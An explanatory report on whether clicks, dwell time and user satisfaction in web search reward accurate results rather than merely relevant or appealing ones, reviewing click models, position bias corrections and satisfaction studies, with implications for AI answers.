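# Did clicks and user satisfaction reward accurate search results, and would they reward accurate AI answers?

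## The question and the vocabulary of web search

A web search engine takes a few words from a user and returns a ranked list of web pages. Since the late 1990s, search companies have recorded what people do with those lists and used the records to change the ranking. These records are usage signals, meaning any user behaviour or feedback that a company can use to judge or train its product, such as a click, the time someone spends on a page, a return visit the next day, or a thumbs-up. Companies that build AI assistants now collect the same kind of signals.

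The optimistic argument about this practice is that people who ask a question generally want a correct answer, so they will click on one, stay with it, return to the product that supplied it and rate it well. A company that adjusts its product to earn more clicks, return visits and good ratings would therefore drift toward correct answers, even if no regulator, editor or fact-checker required it. The argument predicts a tendency toward accuracy and allows for many individual mistakes. It can be tested by checking whether the more accurate of two otherwise similar pages or products tends to get better signals from users.

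Web search is the longest-running test of this argument. Online shops also used customers' past behaviour to recommend goods in the 1990s, but a recommended novel cannot be true or false the way an answer about a drug dose can. Sullivan (1998), in *The Search Engine Report August 4, 1998*, described an early system called Direct Hit, which recorded the results people visited after a search and used them to compile its own list. It moved pages up when people clicked them and down when people passed over them. Gary Culliss, a founder of the company, told Sullivan that a page deep in the list could start to climb after just one person found it. Later that month the search portal HotBot licensed the system for a year, according to InternetNews' *HotBot Gets A Direct Hit* (1998), and its users could press a button to see what earlier searchers had chosen. Sullivan worried that site owners might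 click their own pages to the top and that most users never looked far enough down the list to discover anything good there, but he did not discuss whether popular pages were accurate.

The experiment has since grown very large. In *Google is magical*, an internal presentation from 2017, a Google employee described search as a two-way dialogue with users that had gone through "a few hundred billion rounds". The presentation became public as an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against the company, along with other internal documents and sworn testimony about how Google uses clicks. Outsiders therefore know more about how search engines use such signals than they would from Google's public statements alone.

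### One query, from the keyboard to the next ranking

A query is the words that a person types into a search engine, such as "does yoga help asthma". This example is shortened from a question in TREC's (2022) instructions to people who judge health pages. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a series of search-engine evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992.

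A query expresses what specialists call an information need, and the same query can express different needs. The textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009) gives the example of "python", which one person types to buy a snake and another to learn a programming language. The yoga query is less ambiguous, but the person typing it may have mild asthma and an interest in yoga, or a child who has just come home from hospital.

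The engine now has to choose and order pages. Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* reproduces a 2017 presentation by the Google engineer Eric Lehman that names three "pillars" of ranking: the page's content, references to it elsewhere on the web (chiefly links), and how users have responded to it. For a common query, then, earlier users have had some influence on the order in which a new user sees the pages.

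The search engine returns a results page with ranked links and, often, a direct answer above or beside them. Each link has a caption, which Clarke, Agichtein and colleagues define in *The Influence of Caption Features on Clickthrough Patterns in Web Search* as the title, a short extract and the address. The extract usually consists of passages that contain the words of the query. According to *Evaluation in information retrieval*, it is meant to let users do a final ranking of the documents themselves. They do this before reading any of the pages, so the first choice a search company can record is among captions.

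Suppose our user skips the first two links and clicks on the third. In *Google is magical*, the employee described the ten links as Google's implicit question about which result is best, the captions as background, and the click as the user's answer. The presentation credits the page's plain layout, which people had mocked for years, with making the results good, because clicks on a plain list of links are easy to interpret.

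The search engine then records the click in a log. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described one such log, which Google calls Glue, in its ruling on remedies in the antitrust case. Glue holds the text and language of the query, the user's location and device type, the links and other features on the results page, and the user's clicks, mouse hovers and time spent on that page. It also holds the engine's interpretation of the query, such as a corrected spelling.

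The log doesn't record whether a result was good. A 2020 Google presentation, also among the exhibits that Search Engine Land reproduces, explains how engineers try to infer this from users' behaviour. They start with a small set of results already known to be good or bad, study what users did with each, and look for the same patterns elsewhere. The presenter called translating behaviour into a judgement of quality "really tricky" and said that people had worked on it fairly steadily for more than 15 years. The outcome depends on what "good" meant in the starting set. If it meant "matches the query", the patterns will pick out more pages that match the query.

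Finally, the search engine uses the recorded clicks to adjust its ranking. One component of Google's search, Navboost, adds up clicks and queries from many users, and the court quoted a witness who called it "just a giant table". If enough people who ask about yoga and asthma skip the top two links and settle on the third, such a system can move the third link up. The next person to type the query sees the new order, and their click is added to the table.

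Companies also change the ranking formula deliberately, and they need a way to decide which changes to keep. One way is to hire quality raters, who score search results against written guidelines. In *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*, Sullivan (2020) wrote that more than 10,000 raters worked for Google. Sullivan, a former journalist, was by then the company's public liaison for search.

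The other way is a live experiment, also called an A/B test. The company gives some users a changed version of the product and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Google (2008) described giving small fractions of queries an alternative set of results to observe "real users' reactions (clicks, etc.)". According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, such a test usually starts with 0.1% of people, and the company ran 16,871 of them in 2023. Google looks at what people click, how many queries they make, how often they abandon a query and how long they take to click.

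### Relevance, satisfaction and accuracy

Suppose the third link leads to a personal blog whose author writes that twelve weeks of yogic breathing cure asthma. Medicine has no cure for asthma, so the author is wrong.

The page is nonetheless relevant. Relevance is how well a page matches what the user was looking for, whether or not the page is true. In the textbook's definition, a document is relevant if it addresses the user's information need. This page does so directly, since it names the remedy and the illness and answers yes.

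It may well be satisfying too. Satisfaction is how content a user is with a search or an answer, as the user reports it or as a company infers it from behaviour. Our user finds a clear, friendly page, gets an encouraging answer and stops searching. If asked at that moment, they would probably give a high rating. If they had instead read a careful review of the clinical trials that gave no simple yes or no, they might have been less content and gone back to the results page for a more definite answer.

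The blog lacks accuracy. In this report, a page or an assistant is accurate if the answer it gives is true, judged against expert consensus or other outside evidence. Information retrieval, the academic field that studies search, uses the word differently, to mean the share of documents that a system sorts correctly into relevant and nonrelevant. *Evaluation in information retrieval* advises against that measure because normally more than 99.9% of documents are irrelevant to any given query, so a system could score almost perfectly by returning nothing. The chapter instead recommends precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the system returns. Both measure only whether documents are on topic, so a search engine could score perfectly on them even if every document it returned was false.

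The field had practical reasons for working this way. Its researchers ultimately care whether users are happy, but the chapter calls happiness "elusive to measure" and gives this as part of the reason the standard method uses relevance instead. An assessor can decide fairly quickly whether a page deals with yoga and asthma, but checking whether its claims are true takes medical knowledge, or at least a reliable summary of the evidence.

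Researchers have separated usefulness from correctness most carefully in health search. TREC (2021) ran a health misinformation track, a set of tests in which search systems look for pages on medical questions. It told assessors to judge whether a user would find a page useful, even if they believed the page was wrong or harmful. The top grade, "very useful", was for pages that specifically discussed the effectiveness of the treatment, so a page that was wrong about the treatment could earn it. TREC's reason was that misinformation is a problem because people who search do not recognise it and find it useful. Correctness therefore had to be scored separately. In *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, Clarke, Maistro and Smucker treat a document with incorrect information as harmful, which is worse than nonrelevant, the lowest grade on an ordinary relevance scale.

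### What the argument needs

Usage signals can push a company toward accuracy only if users can tell right answers from wrong ones, their recorded behaviour reflects the difference, and the company acts on that record. The following sections test these conditions in turn, beginning with what a click records.

Many clicks added together can reliably favor the correct page even if users are only slightly better than chance at recognizing it, and not every user needs that ability. Suppose 10,000 people each choose independently between a correct page and an incorrect one. If each has a 51% chance of choosing the correct page, that page will get more clicks about 98% of the time. But if a common misconception or a more appealing caption lowers each person's chance to 49%, the incorrect page will get more clicks about 98% of the time, and collecting more clicks makes that outcome even more likely.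 The direction in which users lean therefore matters much more than how well informed they are.

That lean probably depends on the question. Sullivan's account of quality raters uses the query "carrot cake recipe", and someone who bakes from a bad recipe finds out within a couple of hours. Someone given the wrong opening time finds out when they reach a locked shop. But a person who takes up breathing exercises for asthma may feel better for unrelated reasons, or feel no different for months, and either way not learn whether the page was right.

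Even a user who learns that an answer was wrong may leave no record of it. If a doctor corrects our user two weeks after the search, the log still shows a click on the third result and no further query, just as it would after a successful search. For the correction to count, it has to change something that the company records and can connect with the original answer. The user might return to the results page, rate the answer badly, or switch to another search engine. Some of these acts are much easier to trace to a particular mistake than others. When a user leaves after several bad answers, the company cannot tell from the departure which answers were bad.

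The argument makes the company's part sound more automatic than it is. The company has to decide which signals count as success, and searchers are not the only people it wants to please. *Evaluation in information retrieval* points out that advertisers use search engines too, and that they are happy when customers click through to their sites and buy something. A change to the results page could help advertisers but hurt searchers, or increase clicks while lowering the quality of what people read.

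A company can also make its results more accurate without usage signals. It might write accuracy into the guidelines for its quality raters, or favour medical institutions for medical queries because its managers think it should. Users would benefit, but this would not be evidence for the argument that results become accurate without anyone ordering it. So wherever search results did become more accurate, it matters whether users' behaviour or a decision inside the company caused the change.

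## What a click measures

A search company needs many examples of one result being better than another to train a ranking formula. Around 2000, it usually had to pay experts for them. Joachims (2002) proposed using click logs instead in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*. He observed that users were rarely willing to rate results, but that large search engines already received millions of queries a day and could record the clicks at almost no cost.

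### From clicks to preferences

Users click on the most promising of the links they see, even when all of them are poor. Joachims therefore argued against treating a click as a vote for the page, using figures from LASER, a search engine for the computer science pages at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers had run LASER with three ranking formulas that differed substantially in quality, according to people who judged the results. Over about 1,400 queries, the average rank of the links that users clicked was almost the same for all three formulas.

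Joachims therefore treated clicks as comparisons. In his example, someone searches for "support vector machine", a machine-learning method, and clicks on links 1, 3 and 7. If the user read down the list, they saw link 2 before clicking on link 3, so they probably thought link 3 looked better. By the same reasoning, they probably preferred link 7 to links 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on link 1 yields no comparison because the user skipped nothing above it, and links 8 to 10 yield none because the user may never have looked that far. Joachims then trained a ranking formula to put as many of these pairs as possible in the preferred order. For one group of users, it gave better results than Google after a couple of hundred training examples.

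The method rests on a guess about what users look at before they click. Joachims and several co-authors tested it by tracking users' eyes. *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback* (2005) reported that clicks are "informative but biased". Joachims, Granka and colleagues gave a longer account, with two rounds of experiments, in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007).

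In the first round, 34 Cornell undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions. Some required finding a particular website and others a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. The researchers obtained usable eye recordings from 29 of the students. In the second round, they recruited 22 more students, with usable recordings from 16, and showed each one either Google's normal order, a list with the top two results swapped, or the whole list reversed. None of the students suspected that the results had been changed. Other people then ranked the captions by how likely they seemed to lead to relevant information, and for the second round they also ranked the pages.

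The students mostly read from the top. Before clicking on the third link, they had looked at the second link 83% of the time and the first link 74% of the time. They looked at few captions below the one they clicked. Joachims and colleagues applied the rule above to the first round's clicks, and 81% of the resulting preferences agreed with the judges'. Guessing would have produced 50%, and two judges agreed with each other about 90% of the time. Clicks are therefore fairly good evidence of relevance. The study did not test whether they are also evidence of accuracy, because the judges ranked captions and pages by relevance, even though several of the ten questions had a single right answer.

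The eye recordings also revealed position bias, the tendency of users to look at and click higher-ranked results whatever their merit. Part of the reason is that people look less often at lower results, especially those they have to scroll to see. But the students looked at the first two captions almost equally often and still clicked on the first much more. Google might have been putting the better result first, which the researchers could check using the swapped list. When the judges preferred the first caption, students who clicked on just one of the top two chose it 15 times out of 16. When the judges preferred the second, such students chose it only 7 times out of 17. These numbers are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Joachims and colleagues conjectured that the students trusted Google to have put the best result first, and called the effect trust bias.

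Students clicked further down the reversed list, at an average rank of 4.03 compared with 2.66 for the normal list, so they at least partly noticed that the order was worse. They also settled for captions that the judges had ranked lower. A click on a bad list is therefore weaker evidence of quality than a click on a good list.

Position also affects which results people say they prefer when researchers ask them directly. In *Presentation bias is significant in determining user preference for search results*, 65 users compared different orderings of the same ten results for 12 queries. Their choice of the best result depended more on whether it appeared near the top than on the content of its caption. A company could not avoid this bias just by replacing clicks with a survey.

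### Dividing out position

Google's engineers found position bias in one of their own early signals. The US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a set of notes that became an exhibit in the antitrust case, describes the signal, whose name is redacted. It compared how often Google showed a link with how often users clicked on it, and the link's position distorted the result. Nayak's example was the query "currency conversion". The first link may be reasonable but no better than the second, yet it will still tend to get more clicks because it is first. A ranking that relied on the signal would then keep it there. An engineer developed a version that took position into account.

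Nayak also said that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, because they are easy to manipulate and are a poor proxy for improvements in users' experience. Google still included click counts, used in Navboost, among its more than 100 signals.

Academic researchers usually correct for position with a model that splits a click into two steps. A user has to look at a result before clicking on it, so:

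*chance of a click = chance that the user examines the result × chance that the user clicks after examining it*

*Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026) credits this idea, known as the examination hypothesis, to Richardson and colleagues. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) sets out its most common form, in which a click depends on two factors. The first is the chance that a user examines the result, which depends only on position and so is the same for every result in third place. The second depends only on the query and the result, and researchers call it either relevance or attractiveness. "Attractiveness" is the better name here because it doesn't imply anything about the page behind the caption.

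Inverse propensity weighting is a standard way to divide out the first factor. The propensity is the chance that a user examines a given position. The company divides each click by the propensity of the position where it occurred, adds up the results, and divides the total by the number of times it showed the page. If half of users examine a position, each click there counts as two, because for every user who looked and clicked, there should be another who would have clicked but didn't look.

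The company can't observe the propensities in its log, so it has to estimate them. One way is to show the same result at different positions and compare the clicks. Any difference should come from the position, since the result is the same. Craswell and Taylor altered a major search engine's rankings in this way in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (2008), and found that simple models of position fitted the clicks poorly. Attention doesn't fall steadily from top to bottom. The blog post *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010) notes that the last result on a page gets more clicks than one would expect, because people often jump to the bottom. Its author had worked at Amazon, where the personalisation team took over the bottom of most pages for that reason.

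### A worked example

Suppose many people ask a search engine whether yoga helps asthma. The first result correctly reports what clinical trials have found. The third result is the blog from the previous section, whose author falsely says that yogic breathing cures asthma. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Correct page, rank 1 | False page, rank 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who examine the caption | 90% | 45% |
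| Users who click | 27% | 18% |
| Attractiveness (clicks ÷ examinations) | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Over 1,000 searches, the correct page gets 270 clicks and the false page gets 180. An engine that ranks by raw clicks would keep the pages in their current order. Inverse propensity weighting turns the 270 clicks into 300 (270 ÷ 0.90) and the 180 clicks into 400 (180 ÷ 0.45), so an engine that ranks by corrected clicks would swap the two pages.

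If the swap doesn't change how attractive each caption is, it doubles the false page's clicks to 360 per 1,000 searches and leaves the correct page with 135. Total clicks on the two pages rise from 450 to 495, so the swap would look like an improvement in a live experiment that counted clicks.

The correction worked here. It is meant to estimate how the captions would compare if users looked at both equally often, and the false page's caption is the more attractive one. With other numbers, the same calculation would raise a correct page that was stuck in third place. Correcting for position brings the ranking closer to what users prefer when they read captions, which helps accuracy only if they prefer the correct page's caption.

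In the example, position bias helped the correct page stay first by keeping its click count high. The page must have reached first place for some other reason, perhaps because many medical sites linked to it. Raw clicks tend to preserve the engine's existing order, good or bad. Correcting clicks for position bias gives users more influence over that order, so their ability to recognise a correct answer matters more.

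### How well the correction works now

The swap also depends on the 45% figure, which nobody observed directly. If 72% of users examined the third caption, the false page's attractiveness would be only 0.25 (18 ÷ 72), and the correct page should stay on top. Both versions predict the same clicks. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis point out that many combinations of examination and attractiveness can usually explain the same log. Nearly all earlier methods pick one combination and don't indicate how far to trust it. Their own method produces a range of plausible values for each quantity, so an engineer can see where the data are sparse.

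An experiment would settle the matter in the example, but more data of the same kind would not. The engine could sometimes show the correct page in third place. About 13.5% of users should click on it there if 45% examine that position, and about 21.6% should if 72% do.

Two-tower models, which researchers have used for search at Airbnb and Yandex, contain two neural networks. One scores a result from its content, the other scores the effect of its position, and the model combines the scores to predict clicks. The company then discards the position network and ranks results by the content network alone. In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) proved that such a model can separate the effect of content from the effect of position only if the same results, or results with similar features, appear at different positions.

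Hager and colleagues were trying to explain why earlier studies found that two-tower models performed worse when trained on clicks from a search engine with a better ranking. One cause is that a good engine keeps strong results at the top and weak ones further down, so the log contains few of the comparisons that the model needs. In simulations, they also found that if the model captures users' behaviour imperfectly and its errors are related to where the engine places results, the existing ranking can amplify those errors.

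The standard model also leaves out trust bias. It assumes that position doesn't affect clicks once users have looked at a result, but the Cornell students looked at both of the top two captions and still favoured the first. Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) write in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* that existing methods mainly correct position bias and cannot measure how much bias remains. They propose a way to measure the remaining bias and reduce it during training, and report better rankings on standard benchmarks.

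Results on real search data have been less encouraging. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024) reports tests on logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu, the largest public collection with both real clicks and expert judgements of the results. The usual corrections for click bias brought no clear improvement. Every method trained on clicks matched the experts' judgements less well than simple baselines such as BM25, a traditional formula for matching documents to queries. This happened even when the BM25 score was one of the methods' inputs, so they could have reproduced its better ranking, but training on clicks moved them away from it. The clicks may still have contained uncorrected bias, or Baidu's users may have wanted something different from what the experts rewarded. Either way, a company can't assume that a ranking trained on corrected clicks will match expert opinion.

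### What makes a caption attractive

Even a perfect correction for position would recover only how attractive the caption was. Clarke and colleagues studied what makes a caption attractive, using logs from Microsoft's Windows Live search engine. They looked for pairs of neighbouring results in which the lower one received more clicks. Position favours the upper result, so something else must have outweighed position in these pairs.

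Users often favoured the lower page even when it was not more relevant. Clarke and colleagues found 355 pairs in which users had favoured the lower page and assessors had already read and judged both pages. The lower page was more relevant in 34% of the pairs, equally relevant in 38% and less relevant in 29%. Where the assessors saw a difference, users had favoured the more relevant page only 54% of the time.

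Joachims and colleagues obtained a much higher figure of 78% in their second round, when they compared preferences inferred from clicks with judgements of the pages. Agreement with judgements of the captions was only slightly higher, at 83%. Their students worked on set questions that the judges also knew, whereas the Windows Live users were searching for their own purposes. The captions for the set questions may also have been unusually good guides to the pages. The Windows Live figures come from ordinary searching, so they are probably closer to what a company finds in its logs.

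Clarke and colleagues then compared nearly 5,000 of these inverted pairs with a similar number of pairs in which the upper result had received more clicks, as usual. When only one caption in a pair contained the word "official", it belonged to the lower result in 60% of the inverted pairs but only 38% of the ordinary ones. An address that matched the query exactly made a similar difference. Captions also attracted more clicks when they had an extract, contained more of the query's words in the title, or read like normal prose. Some of these features help a user find the right page, but none shows whether the page's contents are true.

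A further comparison, of individual words, surprised the researchers. "Encyclopedia", "wikipedia" and "medlineplus" (the US National Library of Medicine's health site for the public) were among the words most strongly associated with losing clicks, while "official", "tourism" and "sexy" were associated with gaining them. Clarke and colleagues treated the list as hints that needed further study, and it doesn't show that users distrusted these sources. Someone who types a band's name may skip the encyclopedia article because they want the band's own page. Still, a medical library's name in the caption evidently did not guarantee extra clicks, even though it is a good reason to expect accuracy.

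Bold type in a caption may also affect clicks. Search engines put words from the query in bold, which makes some captions more eye-catching than others. *Beyond Position Bias*, by Yue, Roehrig and Patel, examined whether attractive captions distort clicks as high positions do. According to *Google on presentation bias in search*, they ran live experiments at Google to see how bold words in titles and extracts changed the click rate. An engine that learned from those clicks without correcting for bold type could rank pages higher because of its own formatting rather than their quality.

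Users also respond to a site's name. In *Domain bias in web search*, Ieong, Mishra and colleagues ran a test modelled on blind tastings of Pepsi and Coke. They found that about 25% of the time, a page's domain (the site name in its address) reversed people's preference about which page was more relevant. Click data also showed consistent preferences for particular domains after accounting for position and relevance. Over time, the mix of sites that users clicked on had changed less than the mix that the search engine displayed. A new site with better information could therefore struggle to get the clicks that would move it up the results.

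Ieong and colleagues suggest giving less weight to clicks on reputable domains, since people click some of those results because of the domain name. This makes sense for measuring relevance, but it could do harm when measuring accuracy, because the site's name may be the best evidence in the caption about whether a medical claim is true. A person who can't evaluate a clinical trial may still know that a national health service is more reliable than an anonymous blog. The benefit of counting these clicks fully depends on whether the sites people favour are also accurate, and a supplement shop can have a familiar name too.

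*User browsing models* (2010), by researchers at Google, calls the second factor in the click model "perceived relevance". The name fits because, once a company has corrected for position, a click measures how relevant a page appears to someone who has read only its caption. Clicks can favour accurate pages when the captions contain clues to the truth and users read those clues correctly. The asthma blog's caption may contain a clear "yes", which health searchers tend to prefer, while the careful page's caption mentions mixed results from small trials. The company's only evidence of what users learn from reading the pages is what they do next.

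## Dwell time, abandonment and satisfaction

A search company sees little of what users do after they leave its results page, but it can often see when they come back. Dwell time is the time between clicking a result and returning to the results page. If someone returns after four seconds, the page was probably no use to them. If they return after three minutes, or not at all, they may have found what they wanted.

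### The 30-second rule

Fox, Karnawat and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, tested whether such behaviour matches what users report. They recorded people's searches with a modified browser that also asked how satisfied they were. Clicks, dwell time and the way a search ended were strongly associated with reported satisfaction. Many later researchers took from this work the rule that a click counts as satisfied if the user stays on the page for at least 30 seconds. A common extension also counts the last click of a search, since the user apparently needed nothing more.

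The rule is used to predict whether users would say they were satisfied, without having to ask them. Even a perfect version would therefore count a visit to the asthma blog as a success if the reader believed the blog.

A single threshold also predicts satisfaction poorly, because some pages take longer to read than others. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) describes two cases that the 30-second rule gets wrong. One person searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm", spent 55 seconds on a difficult page and was dissatisfied. Another wanted to know what to serve with chicken parmesan, spent 19 seconds on a page and was satisfied.

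Kim and colleagues used 91,000 clicks on a commercial search engine to estimate how long users stayed on a page when they were more likely to be satisfied than dissatisfied with it. This threshold was about 160 seconds for pages at a second-grade reading level and more than 200 seconds for pages at a twelfth-grade level. It also varied by topic, from about 210 seconds for technical help with computers to much less for shopping.

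These figures make 30 seconds look far too short partly because the researchers balanced their sample so that half the clicks were dissatisfied. In a random sample of clicks from the same search engine, judges rated 82.8% as satisfied. When most clicks are satisfied, a much shorter visit is enough to make satisfaction the better guess. The differences between types of page are therefore more informative than the thresholds.

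The researchers labelled the 91,000 clicks by assuming that users who reworded their query after a click were dissatisfied and that everyone else was satisfied. They called this a crude estimate and tested their final model only against the human judges. The method matters for accuracy because it may count someone who rewords a medical query to get a second opinion as dissatisfied, even though that person is right to check.

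Search companies also have trouble measuring dwell time. Unless they have software in the user's browser, they see only the click and the user's next action on the results page. *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction* gives the example of a search for "Garfield" in which the search engine would record 145 seconds on a result and the browser 40. The user might have followed a link to another site or left the computer during the other 105 seconds.

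Even an exact dwell time doesn't show what the user was doing on the page. Guo's doctoral thesis at Emory University, *Modeling Rich Interactions for Web Search Intent Inference, Ranking and Evaluation* (2012), compared two visits that each lasted 30 seconds. Mouse movements suggested that one user was reading a relevant page and the other was scanning an irrelevant one.

Guo also analysed 211 difficult search tasks by 30 people, who rated how well each search had met their need. The share of their clicks that led to a visit of at least 30 seconds had almost no correlation with these ratings (0.059, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The number of queries had a much stronger correlation (−0.522), and people tended to be less satisfied when they made more of them. Guo suggested that the 30-second rule might have done so badly because the tasks were difficult, which would make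 it least reliable when people most need help.

### Answers that need no click

In another of Guo's studies, ten students and staff at Emory used a phone to complete everyday tasks. One task was to find the next showing of the film *The Social Network*. Google displayed the times at the top of the results page, so a participant could finish it without clicking anything. Researchers call this good abandonment, to distinguish it from abandoning a search because the results are poor.

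Both kinds can leave the same record of a query with no click after it, which is a problem for any measure based on clicks. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 people who search for a shop's opening hours click on a result and stay for 30 seconds. The company then displays the hours on the results page, and 500 of those 700 read them and leave. Satisfied clicks fall from 700 to 200, so a company that judged the change by satisfied clicks would remove the hours, even though everyone still gets the same information and most get it faster.

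The company could instead count searches without clicks as successes when the page shows a direct answer, but it would then count wrong answers as successes too. If it displayed last year's opening hours, the same 500 people would probably read them and leave, and the log would look identical until some of them found the shop closed. Ranked links at least let users choose between sources, and the company can compare their choices. It can't do this with a single answer at the top of the page unless it tests that answer against another one.

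Many medical searches end without a click. Abroms and Yom-Tov (2022), in *The Role of Information Boxes in Search Engine Results for Symptom Searches*, analysed 28,552 Bing searches for 17 symptoms, such as headache and back pain. Many of the results pages included a box of medical information alongside the links and advertisements. When users saw all the main parts of the page, only 41% clicked on anything. Their mouse pointers spent about a quarter of the time over the box, slightly more than over the ordinary links.

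Abroms and Yom-Tov took this as evidence that the boxes worked. It is good evidence that the boxes got people's attention, but a user who was wrongly reassured or gave up would look the same in the data as one who learned what they needed. Bing's clicks also had little to do with the quality of the boxes, because the company had chosen the sources, which were the medical publisher Focus Medica for 14 of the symptoms and Wikipedia for the other three. Clicks could even have counted against a useful box, since the odds that a user would click on a given advertisement were about a third lower when a box showed related searches.

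Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its ranked links, make clicking even less necessary. A company that relies on such answers needs a way other than clicks to tell whether a search succeeded.

### Predicting satisfaction from a whole search

In *A Task Level User Satisfaction Metric and its Application on Improving Relevance Estimation*, Awadallah, Song and He asked many users whether they were satisfied with an entire search. They trained a model to predict the answers from the sequence of each user's actions, including every query, click and pause, then applied it to millions of queries from real search traffic. The model also helped them separate clicks that led to satisfaction from clicks that didn't, which improved their estimates of which pages were relevant.

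Long searches are hard to interpret. Hassan, White and colleagues point out that a user who enters many queries and visits many pages may be struggling to find something or happily exploring a subject. Someone comparing asthma treatments could leave much the same record as someone who can't find any.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Action-level Satisfaction for Search Task Satisfaction Prediction*, tried to solve part of this problem by estimating whether each action satisfied the user. They describe a woman who wanted to know which metals float on water. She tried three queries on Google, spent two to five seconds on each page she opened, and switched to Bing. She then returned to Google with a query that named lithium, sodium and potassium, and found the answer on a page she kept open for 15 seconds. Three earlier models predicted that she was dissatisfied, as one might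 expect from her short visits and reworded queries. The new model identified her last query and click as probably successful.

In this case a human editor confirmed that the woman's answer was correct, but Wang and colleagues counted a search as satisfying if the searcher was satisfied and believed they had found the answer, even if, as they note, the answer was factually wrong. Because they trained and tested the model on searchers' own reports, it could have been perfectly accurate by their standard while counting every convincing falsehood as a success.

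Other researchers asked outsiders to judge whether users were satisfied. This avoids interrupting users, but the outsiders have to guess what the user wanted. Guo and colleagues had this difficulty with 175 searches from computers in Emory's library. They could see the queries, clicks and pages, but for 43% of the searches they could not decide whether the search had succeeded.

Jiang, Hassan Awadallah and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding and Predicting Graded Search Satisfaction*, paid crowd workers to review 476 Bing searches, each with at least two queries. Three workers rated each search from 1 to 5 for satisfaction, and rated the results of each query as very useful (2 points), somewhat useful (1) or not useful (0). The total usefulness of the results correlated only weakly with satisfaction, at 0.27. Dividing that total by the number of queries raised the correlation to 0.77. This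 may be partly because the same workers gave both ratings, but it makes sense that people care how much work it takes to find an answer.

As a result, a search that is more likely to lead to the right answer can score lower. Suppose one user finds the asthma blog with a single query, and workers miss its error and rate the results as very useful. That search scores 2 points per query. Another user runs three queries to compare the evidence, and the workers give the results 1, 2 and 1 points. This user has found twice as much useful information and is more likely to be right, but the search scores only 1.33 points per query.

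In *Beyond Success Rate*, Machmouchi, Awadallah and colleagues (2017) treated a search as a timeline of actions, each with a positive or negative effect on the user, and combined these effects into a measure of utility. On a sample of searches on Microsoft's Bing, utility matched graded ratings of satisfaction better than a simple prediction of success or failure did. It was also better at detecting differences between versions of Bing in live experiments with millions of users. Machmouchi and colleagues reported that Bing had made such measures its top-level test for the thousands of live experiments it ran each year.

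By 2017, Bing was using predicted satisfaction to help decide which changes to keep. But the researchers had chosen this measure by comparing it with ratings of satisfaction, so a change that helped people reach believable but false answers faster could have improved Bing's score.

### Satisfied users with wrong answers

To measure how often this happens, researchers have to know what users were looking for and whether they found it. In *Find it if you can*, Ageev, Guo and colleagues (2011) made this possible by turning search into a game. They gave players timed sets of ten real questions from sites such as Yahoo! Answers. Players could use Google, Yahoo or Bing, and had to submit each answer with the address of a page that supported it. Those who submitted the most correct answers won a bonus.

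According to Guo's thesis, the researchers recruited 200 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and removed those who had broken the rules or failed even trivial questions. The remaining 159 players carried out 1,487 searches on 40 questions. They submitted an answer in 87% of the searches but a correct one in only 65%, so about one in four submitted answers was wrong. In nearly two-thirds of the failed searches, the player submitted a wrong answer instead of moving on without one.

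Guo interprets a submitted answer as a sign that the player was satisfied and believed it. This probably overstates how many players were deceived, since players competing against a clock may submit guesses. On the other hand, the researchers marked an answer as correct if the page the player cited contained it. This catches guesses and misreadings, but it could miss a wrong answer copied from a page that was itself wrong.

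Failed searches took an average of 276 seconds and 4.0 queries, compared with 182 seconds and 2.3 queries for successful ones. The researchers then tested how well a model could predict a search's outcome from such differences. The table compares the best version of their model with a rule that always predicts success.

| What counts as success | Always predicting success | Model using behaviour |
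|---|---|---|
| The player submitted an answer | 87% right | 88% right |
| The player submitted a correct answer | 65% right | 68% right |
| The last page visited contained the answer | 60% right | 69% right |

The model identified some failures that the simple rule could not catch, so the players' behaviour contained some information about correctness. But even with every query, click and pause, it misclassified almost a third of the searches when success meant a correct answer. It improved most on the simple rule when it only had to predict whether the player had ended on a page with the answer. The log is a better record of whether players found the right page than of whether they took the right answer from it.

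The game did not ask players how satisfied they were. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *"Satisfaction with Failure" or "Unsatisfied Success"*, measured success and satisfaction separately. According to a talk on the paper by Matsumura (2018), a software engineer, users were satisfied but had failed in 28.3% of the searches, and had succeeded but were dissatisfied in another 12.0%. Judging success by satisfaction would therefore have been wrong for 40.3% of the searches, compared with an expected 50% for a coin toss.

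At least 32% of the searches that satisfied users were failures. Satisfied failures made up 28.3% of all searches, and at most 88% of searches can have been satisfying, since 12.0% were dissatisfied successes (28.3 ÷ 88 ≈ 32%). The true share was higher if any users failed and knew it. A company that gave extra weight to whatever satisfied users had clicked on would therefore often promote pages that had not helped them succeed.

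The two kinds of error partly cancel when a company calculates an average. In this experiment, satisfaction would still have overstated the success rate by 16.3 percentage points, but that might not matter much if the company only wanted to compare two versions of its product and the gap was the same for both. The errors matter more in ranking, where each one affects a particular page. Dissatisfied successes, for example, count against pages that helped.

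Liu and colleagues also looked for factors behind users' satisfaction. Experts judged how readable and credible the documents were, and users reported how difficult and interesting they found each task and how much they already knew about it. A readable page is not always credible, so users' satisfaction could differ from their success, as with the asthma blog.

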